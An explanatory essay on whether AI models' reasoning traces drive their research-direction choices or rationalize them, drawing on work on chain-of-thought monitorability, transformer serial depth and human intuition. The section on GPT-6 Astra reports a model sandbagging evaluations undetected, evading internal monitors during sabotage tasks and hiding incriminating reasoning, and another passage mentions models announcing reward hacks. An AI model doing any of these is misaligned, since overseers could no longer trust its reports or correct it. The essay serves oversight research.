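# Do AI systems reason their way to a research direction, or judge first and explain afterwards?

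## What does it mean to ask whether a research choice was reasoned?

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding agents, usually write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought or trace, before they give an answer. When the answer is a decision about what to research next, the trace reads like an argument for one line of work over another. That argument may have produced the decision, or the decision may have been effectively fixed before the model wrote anything. We can't tell which happened by reading the trace.

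In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) put such decisions to eight models. They gave each model a short description of a real machine-learning project, covering its goal, the hypotheses tested and the results. In one project, researchers had built a system that generates research ideas and an "execution agent" that implements them, then trained the system by rewarding ideas that did well when executed. More than 90% of the ideas ran, and the average reward rose. But the highest reward did not rise, the ideas became simpler and less varied, and ideas that came with longer reasoning ran less often. The model had to choose what the project should pursue next. Option A was to improve the execution agent so it could implement more complex ideas. Option B was to work on verification tasks and on a more principled way to combine verifying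 and generating in training. Trehan and Chopra instructed the model to think step by step, write down its thought process and finish with one letter.

GPT-OSS 120B, a model from OpenAI, wrote a paragraph of reasons and answered A. It wrote that training had collapsed onto simple ideas because complex ones could not be executed reliably, and that a better execution agent would make the ideas with more potential usable. Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic, got the same description and answered B. It called the flat maximum and the lost diversity "the critical failure" and, given the 90% rate, treated execution as "a secondary concern".

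Both paragraphs are sensible, and both cite results that were in the prompt. There is no answer key for choosing between them. The project's own authors recommended A, and B came from a similar paper's list of future work, but Trehan and Chopra point out that B could still be the better option. They scored only the final letter, so their scores don't show whether the reasoning in the paragraph led to that choice. They also gave every model 80 such pairs twice, once in each order, and the choice changed with the order in 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs, depending on the model. The projects were the same both times, so in many of the pairs where the choice changed, it plausibly depended on the position of the options, which is not a reason to pursue a line of research.

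For now, people make most decisions of this kind. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any company relied on them to set research agendas. But AI agents are already making some of the smaller decisions. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a 12-week experiment in which people picked broad themes and 936 AI agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small open models and minor variants of existing benchmarks. Anyone responsible for such a system will want to know why it makes these choices, and its reasoning traces are the obvious place to look. But disputing the reasons written there will not change the choices if those reasons did not produce them.

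### From prompt to answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To produce each token, the model runs the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms the output of the layer below, and the top layer gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. The software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the stack again. A trace of three hundred tokens takes three hundred forward passes, and the letter "A" at the end takes one more.

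In the notation of *Position* (2026), a paper on training models for self-consistency, with *p* for the prompt, *c* for the trace and *a* for the answer, the model samples twice:

*c* ~ P(*c* | *p*), and then *a* ~ P(*a* | *p*, *c*).

The difficulty comes from the second expression, because the pass that yields the answer draws on both the trace and the prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes to the answer, one from the prompt through the trace and a shortcut directly from the prompt.

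If GPT-OSS 120B took the longer route, its sentence about complex ideas failing in execution raised the probability of A, and a different paragraph could have led to a different letter. If it took the shortcut, the project description alone had already made A likely, and almost any paragraph would have ended in A. The two routes can also combine. The description makes the model favour A, that preference affects each sentence it writes, and the model then bases its answer on text that favoured A from the start. In that case, deleting the paragraph would leave A in place, but rewriting it to argue for B might not. A trace can also affect the answer at first and then stop affecting it partway through. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work by Boppana and colleagues, who found models that keep generating reasoning long after they have settled on an answer, and called such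 text "performative".

Writing out its reasoning helps a model on some tasks because information moves only upward through the layers during a forward pass. A result from a late layer can't return to an early one for further work unless the model writes it out as a token (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*). This limits how much serial reasoning a model can do in one pass, meaning reasoning in which each step needs the result of the one before. Longer chains have to go through the trace, which then serves as the model's working memory. This is the basis for the argument that a trace is trustworthy on tasks the model cannot do without it. We can infer much less from this limit about how many considerations a pass can weigh side by side.

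### What a trace does and what it reports

Researchers can make a model answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, which is called direct prediction. For a choice between two options, they only need to look at the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" right after the prompt. Comparing that answer with the one the model gives after a trace is a first test of whether the choice depended on the trace. A choice can depend on only part of the trace.

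Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, count a trace as necessary for an answer only if the model, answering directly, would give that answer with a probability below 1%. This strict threshold suits a medical diagnosis with many candidate diseases but is a poor fit for a choice between two research directions. A model with no view would pick A half the time, so a trace leading to A could meet the threshold only if the model would otherwise be nearly certain to pick B. For choices like the one between the execution agent and the verification tasks, the evidence that an answer depends on the trace will mostly be a shift in probabilities over many pairs, and seldom proof about a single answer.

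A rationalization is a justification written for a choice that was already made by other means. It can still be true and honest. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of the model's features worked like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60"), while others did calculation. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but it poorly describes what the model had done. Barez and colleagues class such an account as "lossy, not false". GPT-OSS 120B's paragraph could be a rationalization of this kind. Even if the model had settled on A at the outset, complex ideas would still have had the lower execution rate, and a better execution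 agent might still be the right thing to build.

Faithfulness concerns what a trace reports. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) quotes Jacovi and Goldberg's 2020 definition, which calls an interpretation faithful when it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". A trace can fail by giving reasons that played no part or by leaving out something that did. It does not have to include every internal computation, but Barez and colleagues require it to identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combined. They also require the conclusion to depend on the written steps. A looser definition, which requires only that a trace report the factors behind the answer, treats that dependence as a separate question. The separation matters here because the two questions can have different answers. If the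 low execution rate for complex ideas tilted GPT-OSS 120B toward A in its first pass, and the paragraph then cited that rate, the paragraph named the right factor but did not affect the choice. A trace can also be essential to reaching the answer yet omit the factor that decided it.

A monitor is a person or a model that reads traces to learn what the writer is doing and why. Monitorability, in the definition that Bürger and colleagues adopt from Guan and colleagues, is a monitor's ability to accurately predict a specified property of an agent's actions. It therefore depends on which property is specified. Any reader could predict the letter B from Opus 4.5's paragraph, but the same paragraph may be useless for predicting whether the order of the options influenced that letter. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) keeps monitorability separate from faithfulness.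 The distinction makes sense, since a trace in a private notation might record the model's reasoning perfectly without helping any monitor.

### Directions, taste and where the options come from

A research direction is the question or line of work that a project takes up next. Skill at choosing a direction does not guarantee skill at working out how to pursue it, or the reverse. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) tested models against the published work of a leading political scientist and found that the newest ones design better studies but mostly fail to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared models' research proposals with what human research communities went on to publish and found nearly the opposite, with models sharing many of a community's directions but seldom arriving at its concrete approaches. The two papers use different standards, since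 a model can propose directions a field is already taking without finding a better question than a strong scholar would. Under either standard, a model's score for designing studies does not show how well it chooses them.

Research taste is skill at choosing directions and experiments that turn out well when no rule gives the answer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define it as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and distinguish it from implementation, which is coding and running the experiments. Their benchmark gives the model a fixed problem, so it measures the experimental part of taste but not the choice of direction. Kanke describes taste as judging which experiments are worth running before anyone knows their outcomes.

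Choosing between given options also differs from thinking the options up. Trehan and Chopra's models only chose. Kanke's agents did both: six models, working alone or as teams, read recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments for each and then ranked the five. Separate AI systems ran the experiments and judged them. Of 415 proposals, 194 came out as sound, valuable and new, which is a respectable yield. The ranking was less impressive. An agent's top choice matched the most valued experiment more often than a random pick would have, but Kanke found no evidence that it beat simply taking the experiment the agent had written down first. (Writing an experiment first may already express a preference, so this does not show that the agents had none.)

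Generating a research direction requires a model to write more than selecting one does. A direction takes at least a sentence to state, which means dozens of forward passes. An agent that thinks up its own directions therefore always writes at least those sentences, whereas picking one of two directions that somebody else has written takes a single token. This makes selection a cleaner test of whether an unwritten judgment is enough to make the choice. It is also less realistic, because a working agent mostly has to find its own options. Trehan and Chopra leave the comparison with free-form generation to future work.

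### Three possible answers

The choice may need written steps. GPT-OSS 120B's argument for A has three steps, each of which depends on the one before: complex ideas fail in execution, so training shifts toward simple ideas, so a better execution agent would make the stronger ideas workable again. If a model cannot work through steps like these inside a forward pass, direct prediction should be clearly worse at picking directions, and a monitor who reads the trace is reading at least part of what produced the choice.

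The model may instead make the choice in one unwritten judgment. It has learned from a vast amount of scientific writing, and a single forward pass might weigh many faint signals about the two options together, which requires a lot of parallel computation but few sequential steps. The written reasoning would then be a rationalization, and the model would mostly choose the same options without it. The crudest signal, resemblance to the project description, does not explain the models' behaviour. Always choosing the option that more resembled the description would have matched the authors' choices in 80% of Trehan and Chopra's pairs, while the best model matched them in 67.5%. Subtler signals might still explain the choices. Calling such a choice "intuitive" means only that the model computed it without written steps. The word implies nothing about experience or the quality of the judgment.

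The remaining possibility is a mixture, in which written steps feed into an unwritten weighing. Bürger and colleagues illustrate it with a diagnosis: a model might need to convert laboratory values into familiar units in writing, and then take the patient's age into account within a single forward pass. The model needs the trace, but the influence of age never has to appear in it. Research choices are closely similar. In another of Trehan and Chopra's pairs, about a system that routes scientific tasks among several AI agents, Opus 4.5 worked out that 90% accuracy per step leaves about a 35% chance of getting through ten steps (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and then preferred making long tasks reliable over building better infrastructure. Anyone can check the calculation, but it doesn't follow that long tasks should come first. Similarly, the trace contains all the results Opus 4.5 cites in its argument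 for verification tasks, but the weighing that made one "critical" and another secondary took place in the forward passes that produced those words.

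## Why should reasoning that a task requires be visible to a reader?

In July 2025 Korbak and colleagues, a group of about forty researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, made the case for reading models' traces. They accepted that a trace is an incomplete record of how a model reaches its answer, but argued that some tasks require a model to do part of its reasoning in the text, where a monitor can read it.

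The first premise is the limit on serial reasoning described above, which holds for transformers, the layered design behind nearly all leading models. If a chain of dependent steps is too long for the layers to complete in one pass, it has to go through the text the model writes.

The argument also assumes that people can understand what the model writes. The architecture doesn't guarantee this. A model could in principle use the word "cat" to store a carried digit, and no reader would know. Korbak and colleagues expect current models to use words much as people do, because the models first learned to predict a vast amount of human writing. They define the externalized reasoning property as the claim that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer must use its trace as working memory, and that by default humans can understand the trace. The need for a trace follows from the transformer's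 layers, but whether people can understand it depends on training. Korbak and colleagues warn that outcome training, which rewards a correct final answer whatever the trace contains, could let the text drift away from ordinary language.

Tests on models from 2025 support the premise about readability. For *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, researchers at Google DeepMind had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade five models' reasoning traces for hard exam questions and puzzles they had answered correctly. It scored whether a person could follow each trace (legibility) and whether the trace contained every step a person would need to reach the same answer (coverage). GPT-OSS 120B, which chose the execution agent in the example above, scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. No model averaged below 95% on either. However, a complete set of written steps doesn't prove that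 the model used them, and none of these models was trying to hide anything.

If both premises hold, some of the reasoning behind a hard answer appears in readable text. Korbak and colleagues state that other relevant reasoning may not appear there, and Bürger and colleagues have since found influences missing even from traces that the model needed.

### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a trace to be informative. The first is necessity, meaning that the model can't complete the task without writing. The second is propensity, meaning that the model could do without writing but tends to write out its reasoning anyway. The argument about layers supports only the first. Models that cheated on a task have often announced it in the trace, with phrases such as "Let's hack", but Korbak and colleagues say they don't know how much of this came from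 necessity and how much from propensity.

On easy tasks, a reader can rely only on the model's propensity to write out its reasoning. If a model can settle on an answer in one pass, nothing in its architecture ties the text to the answer. Propensity can also fade while the model stays just as capable. A developer might penalise long traces during training, which could teach the model to skip important steps, or the model might learn that someone reads its traces and write accordingly. Necessity holds up better under such pressure, because a model that stopped writing steps it needed would start to fail the task. The model could still try to disguise those steps, but *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* summarises a July 2025 finding by Emmons and colleagues that models struggled to evade monitors when they needed the trace.

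That finding rests on a distinction between a trace that rationalizes the answer and one that computes it. A trace computes the answer when the model works it out in the text and could not have reached it otherwise. Earlier demonstrations of misleading traces mostly involved questions the models could answer without writing. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues explained those failures as rationalization.

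A model may rely on its trace even when it doesn't need to. Someone who can add 36 and 59 mentally may still do it on paper, and a slip on the paper will then give the wrong total. So if a model can choose a research direction in one pass, its trace isn't guaranteed to have affected a given choice, but it may have. Finding out requires tests on the trace itself.

### Wide computations and deep ones

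Whether a task needs a trace depends less on how much computation it involves than on how that computation is arranged. Suppose a model scores a research direction on twenty cues, such as its cost, its novelty and how well similar projects have gone. The model multiplies each cue *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the products:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀.

No product depends on another, so the model can do all twenty multiplications at once. It can then add the products in pairs, which leaves ten numbers, then five, three, two and one. That takes five rounds of addition, or six rounds including the multiplication. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* rounds, rounded up. A thousand cues would need only ten rounds of addition, so the computation is shallow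 even when there are many cues.

Now suppose the model has to make twenty updates, each to the result of the one before:

*s*₁ = *f*(*s*₀, *x*₁), *s*₂ = *f*(*s*₁, *x*₂), … , *s*₂₀ = *f*(*s*₁₉, *x*₂₀).

The rule *f* might square the running number, add the next number on a list and keep the last six digits. This computation is narrow but deep, because each update needs the result of the one before. A list of twenty numbers therefore takes twenty rounds, even in a model with a wider network. Doubling the list to forty numbers would add twenty rounds, whereas going from twenty cues to forty would add only one.

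In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much intermediate tokens add to what a transformer can compute. A small example of the problems they consider is finding which of five books ends up leftmost on a shelf after a series of swaps, such as exchanging the books in positions 2 and 5, then those in 1 and 2. The shelf is a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states (here the 120 possible orders of the books) and moves to another with each instruction. Earlier proofs had shown that no transformer that answers immediately can simulate every finite-state machine on inputs of any length, if a standard but unproven assumption in complexity theory holds.

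Those proofs show that everything a transformer can compute in one pass belongs to a class of problems called TC⁰. Circuits of fixed depth can solve any problem in this class, however long the input, using gates that each take any number of inputs and switch on when enough of them are on. A weighted vote is one of the simplest of these problems, since a single gate can decide whether the total passes a threshold. On the same assumption, such circuits cannot follow the books through an unlimited number of swaps.

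A model can get around this limit by writing a token for the new order after every swap, because each pass then only has to read the latest order and apply one more swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with a number of intermediate tokens proportional to the length of the input, a transformer (in a slightly idealised form) can simulate any finite-state machine. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length (about twenty tokens for an input of a million), the gain in power is slight at best, and they found no concrete problem on which it would help. With a polynomial number of tokens, such as the square or cube of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The limit on single passes still stands. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that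 essentially all known results for transformers without intermediate tokens put them inside TC⁰.

These theorems concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't settle whether a particular model needs a trace for twenty swaps. Any two consecutive swaps combine into a single rearrangement of the shelf, whatever books are on it. A model could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in five rounds, as with the sum. The squaring rule has no obvious shortcut of this kind, because a single formula for twenty updates would contain the starting number raised to a power of more than a million. So a task that a person would work through one step at a time may still have a shallow solution, and a model may have learned it.

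### How many steps fit into one pass

Brown-Cohen and colleagues quantified the argument about layers with a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of elementary operations, such as single additions, that a model can carry out between one readable token and the next. They calculated an upper limit of 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized model from Google, and 4,490 for the smallest model in the same family.

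Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a closely related measure and give an approximation for standard transformers:

depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width of the network, *S* is the length of the text in tokens and the half-brackets mean rounding up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of about 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling its width would add only 5%, while doubling its layers would double the depth. Developers have mostly made their models more capable in other ways than by adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in models with published weights, and that none of those that reason in text exceeds 17,000.

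A depth of several thousand operations may not be enough for twenty updates, because each operation is tiny and one useful step, such as looking up a link between two items, takes a great many of them. A model also has to learn to chain such steps internally. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps models can chain, using a puzzle whose depth can be set exactly. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model gets a list of all the links and the end point of one path, and has to name the first stop on the way there without writing anything first. All the paths look alike from the centre, so the model must follow the links one after another.

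A tiny transformer that Xu and colleagues trained from scratch managed three steps without writing them out. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, both much larger, managed five after training on the puzzle. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026 that outsiders can't train, managed seven after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. These figures are generous, because Xu and colleagues counted a depth as reached if the model did detectably better than guessing. Models trained to write the steps out solved puzzles of twenty steps, the deepest in the study, after only twenty rounds of training adjustments.

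Size helped more with breadth than with depth. The tiny transformer failed when there were ten paths to choose from, and the large models handled ten easily. If this holds beyond path-finding, larger models are improving faster at the wide, shallow computation needed to weigh cues than at long chains of dependent steps. That would help monitors on deep tasks, but it would also let models make better research judgments without writing out their reasoning.

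The limit on depth isn't permanent, however. Xu and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers learned to look at least fifteen steps ahead in one pass, almost perfectly, after training on a mixture of shallow and deep puzzles. Models that Xu and colleagues trained only on five-step puzzles could solve some eight-step ones, but training directly on six, seven or eight steps failed. The models mainly struggled to discover a long method when the only feedback was on the final answer. A developer who supplied easier training problems, deliberately or not, might get a model past this difficulty without adding layers. Sheffield and colleagues mention a related technique from 2024 that trains a model to combine several written steps into one pass without changing its depth.

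Language models do some unwritten planning even in ordinary prose. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) studied Qwen-3 models of several sizes and found internal features that represent a word before the model writes it. A feature for "accountant", for example, causes the model to write "an" instead of "a" just before the word. This ability grew with model size, although even the large models seldom planned far ahead when completing rhyming couplets. Choosing an article is much simpler than composing a paragraph of scientific reasons, but a rationalization would need the same basic mechanism, in which the model represents the conclusion first and then writes words that lead up to it.

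Korbak and colleagues anticipated that fewer tasks would require a trace as models did more complex reasoning internally. The figure of seven steps comes from one kind of puzzle and a model that OpenAI has since superseded, so it shouldn't be used as a cut-off for which tasks require a trace today.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model to date, on 3 September 2026. The accompanying *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol", its predecessor. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what its reasoning trace contains and less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks.

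Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. The company found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may mostly be confined to "lower reasoning tasks". This fits the 2025 argument well. A model that can do a task without writing can leave things out of the trace without doing the task worse, but it has less freedom to omit them when it needs the trace as working memory. The decline therefore matters most for decisions that take little serial reasoning, and choosing a research direction could be one of them.

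The cause of the decline is unclear, but one possibility is a change in architecture. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers more than once before producing a token, so the model does more serial work per token. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, responded to the concerns by saying that the computation in the company's current leading models is between half and twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's last models before Astra may have been no deeper than GPT-4, or somewhat shallower. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as those models and still fit his description.

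Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Some experimental designs already go much further by feeding the model's internal state back into the first layer, where a transformer would feed in a token. This removes the bottleneck on which Korbak and colleagues' argument depends. A thousand such steps would make the opaque computation roughly a thousand times as deep, with nothing for a monitor to read along the way. In *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report based on 25 expert interviews and a literature review, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues conclude that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes effectively. Anyone who relies on Korbak and colleagues' argument should therefore specify the model and date to which they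 are applying it.

### When the argument covers a research choice

On a hard exam question, a correct answer is evidence that the reasoning took place. If a model can't solve the problem in one pass but still reliably gets it right, it must have done the remaining steps in the trace. This is why *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* graded only traces that ended in correct answers. A choice between research directions has no answer key, so the letter GPT-OSS 120B chose doesn't show whether it completed any chain of steps. It would have produced a letter and a sensible paragraph either way.

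An argument written in steps doesn't show that the choice required those steps either. The paragraph in favour of the execution agent had three dependent steps, and Xu and colleagues measured up to seven in a single pass. The comparison is loose, because following a link in a puzzle is much simpler than working out why training collapsed onto simple ideas. Even so, we can't assume that the argument was too long for one pass. The model might also have chosen the same letter in a shallower way, such as by weighing how feasible, novel and well supported each option looked.

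Other ways of choosing would require deep computation. A model might work out what each project would probably find, what the team would do next in each case, and how the value of those later projects affects the current choice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 proof about planning problems of roughly this form, in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit can solve such problems in general. A model that really chose by looking ahead in this way, over enough stages, would have to write down some of its planning.

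The argument therefore applies to a research choice only if two conditions hold. The choice must depend on the result of a chain of steps, each building on the one before, that is too long for this model to complete in one pass. There must also be no shallower computation that would lead the model to the same choice.

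## Do human researchers choose by reasoning, and can they say why they chose?

Psychologists have spent decades studying skilled judgments that the people making them can't fully explain. Their work gives some idea of what a judgment made without written reasoning can achieve, and how far to trust an explanation of it.

### Gut feelings and stated reasons

AI researchers commonly use "taste" to mean a mixture of gut feeling and knowledge. The gut feeling is a fast sense that a direction is promising, or that an odd result is worth chasing. The knowledge is what a researcher can state and argue from, such as how transformers work, which methods have already failed and what the field most needs. This knowledge can overrule a gut feeling or just supply an explanation for it, and in both cases an observer sees a researcher giving reasons.

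In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), the AI researcher Chris Olah describes taste as roughly the ability to choose good problems, and suggests ways to practise it. In one exercise, a researcher lists some ideas, asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and then discusses the ones they still disagree about. The mentor can rate the ideas by instinct, but the discussion requires reasons. Olah also collected suggestions from other researchers. Rachel Prudden suggests imagining that another group has published the paper you have in mind, and asking whether you are excited to read it. This test requires only a feeling. Preetum Nakkiran suggests writing a few pages on why the question is appealing, what an answer would be worth and which results seem likely. The document would look a lot like a model's reasoning trace, but he recommends writing it once you have decided to spend more than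 a month on the project, so you write down the reasons after making the choice. They could still change it, since he also recommends getting feedback on them.

Olah hopes that researchers will come to feel most excited by the problems they think are most important. A researcher who did would rarely notice a conflict between feeling and argument, and so would have little evidence about which one determined their choices.

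The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) explains that he meant people can do skilled things without being able to describe what they are doing, and can make fine distinctions without being able to say what they are based on. This is usually called tacit knowledge, and choosing a research problem could depend on it. A researcher might correctly and repeatedly sense which questions will be productive, yet be unable to name the features that distinguish them from the others.

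Scientists often remember ideas coming to them without any apparent reasoning beforehand. Nisbett and Wilson quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who recalled that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, though nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led up to it. Such stories are weak evidence because they rely on memory and mostly concern solutions to problems the scientists had already chosen.

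### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who studied both human and machine problem solving, wrote in 1992 that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." In his account of expert intuition, a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information provides the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). They were surprised by how much they agreed, because Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where intuition fails and Klein had spent much of his showing where it works.

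The account began with chess, where William Chase and Simon estimated in 1973 that a master can immediately recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Strong players take about a decade of serious play to learn them. A master who recognises a position can find a good move without calculating every possible continuation. Earlier work by Adriaan de Groot had found that mediocre players often didn't consider the best moves. Recognition therefore affects which moves a player considers, as well as which one the player chooses. It seems loosely analogous to the wide, shallow computation described earlier for transformers, because it matches many features at once and needs few dependent steps, although a brain is not a stack of layers.

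Experts also reason in steps about what they have recognised. When Klein and two colleagues studied fire crew commanders in the 1980s, they found that each commander usually came up with only one option, rather than comparing two as they had expected. The commanders imagined carrying it out, and if it seemed to work, they did it. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and they turned to the next most plausible option only when they couldn't easily fix the first.

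A researcher may work in much the same way, thinking of one direction and then imagining the experiments, the likely results and what could go wrong. Notes from that process would contain real reasoning about whether the plan could succeed, but perhaps nothing about why the researcher thought of it first. The AI agents in Kanke's experiment may have done something similar, since there was no evidence that their considered rankings were better than taking the first experiment they had written down.

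Some experts can't give any reasons at first, even when their judgments rest on real evidence. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could detect infants developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't initially say how, so the researchers questioned them closely about specific past cases. This identified a range of cues, some not yet in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital later confirmed the findings.

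Goldberg (1970) asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then fitted a weighted sum of eleven test scores to each clinician's judgments, like the sum of twenty cues in the earlier example. On new cases, these formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, probably because a formula always gives the same answer for the same profile and people often don't. This doesn't prove that the clinicians were computing weighted sums, but a judgment that feels like a subtle reading of a whole case may get most of its accuracy from a computation that a model could easily do in one forward pass.

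### Can researchers learn which directions pay off?

Kahneman and Klein argue that an intuition deserves trust only if the environment contains cues that reliably go with certain outcomes, and the person has had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with prompt and unambiguous feedback. Firefighting meets both conditions, because burning buildings usually show some signs before they collapse and experienced commanders have seen many fires. Stock prices fail the first condition, because any public information that predicted a price would already have changed it. Long-term political forecasting fails it too, and Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

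Designing experiments meets the second condition better than choosing directions does. A researcher may learn within hours or days whether a machine-learning experiment was informative, but finding out whether a direction was good can take years. Olah writes that a real test of even a single research idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. At four a year, ten years would yield forty outcomes. Forty outcomes might teach a researcher something, since a child learns to tell dogs from cats without thousands of examples. But the cues that distinguish good directions are presumably much fainter, and the field changes during those ten years.

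Most of Olah's exercises give researchers more feedback, but of lower quality. A mentor can rate thirty ideas in an afternoon, but a student who learns to predict those ratings also learns the mistakes in the mentor's taste. Christian Szegedy, another AI researcher, told Olah that most of his errors in research came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned about survivorship bias, since we hear mainly from people who succeeded after ignoring their mentors.

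Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein cite Robin Hogarth's example of an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, which made his predictions come true. Research probably has a milder version of this problem. When a famous laboratory chooses a direction, talented people and money will follow, and the direction may succeed because of them. Directions the laboratory rejects may never be tested, so nobody finds out if rejecting them was a mistake.

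A person can therefore be skilled at one part of a job and have little skill at another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is typical of professionals. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A researcher could likewise have good intuitions about experiments and poor ones about research directions, yet feel equally sure of both. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is an unreliable guide to whether an intuition is right.

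Researchers' intuitions can fail even on questions of study design. In a 1971 study by Amos Tversky and Kahneman, sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, said what sample sizes they considered appropriate for various studies. They chose badly when they followed their intuitions, although they knew the relevant rules. Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate sample sizes instead. No comparable formula exists for choosing a research direction, so the study doesn't imply that a written argument would work better than intuition for that choice. Experiments can measure how well experts predict research results.

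### Explaining a choice after making it

Someone who judges well may still be wrong about what led them to a judgment. Nisbett and Wilson tested this by changing a detail of a situation, measuring whether the change affected people's responses, and then asking those people what had influenced them.

In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when the interviewer asked about it. The models in Trehan and Chopra's experiment wrote sensible arguments about research, but the order of the options still changed some of their choices, so good reasons are not evidence that position had no effect.

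In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs, including "ocean-moon", and later did a word-association task in which they had to name, for example, a detergent. On average, memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave a pair as the reason for an answer. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect. For some answers, though, far more students claimed an effect than could have experienced one.

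Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice mostly judge what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than remember how they made it. As evidence, they described some of the experiments to people who had not taken part. These outsiders predicted much the same influences that the participants had reported, including the wrong ones. On this view, an explanation is correct whenever the real cause is also obvious. If a researcher says she dropped a project because it was too expensive, she may well be right, but a colleague who knew the budget would have guessed the same. A reason that any informed outsider could have given is weak evidence of how the person made that particular choice.

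These studies have weaknesses, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Position may have been only one of several causes of a choice, and some shoppers may have denied its influence to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't rule out that people could sometimes report their reasons accurately, for instance if an experimenter interrupted them during a decision.

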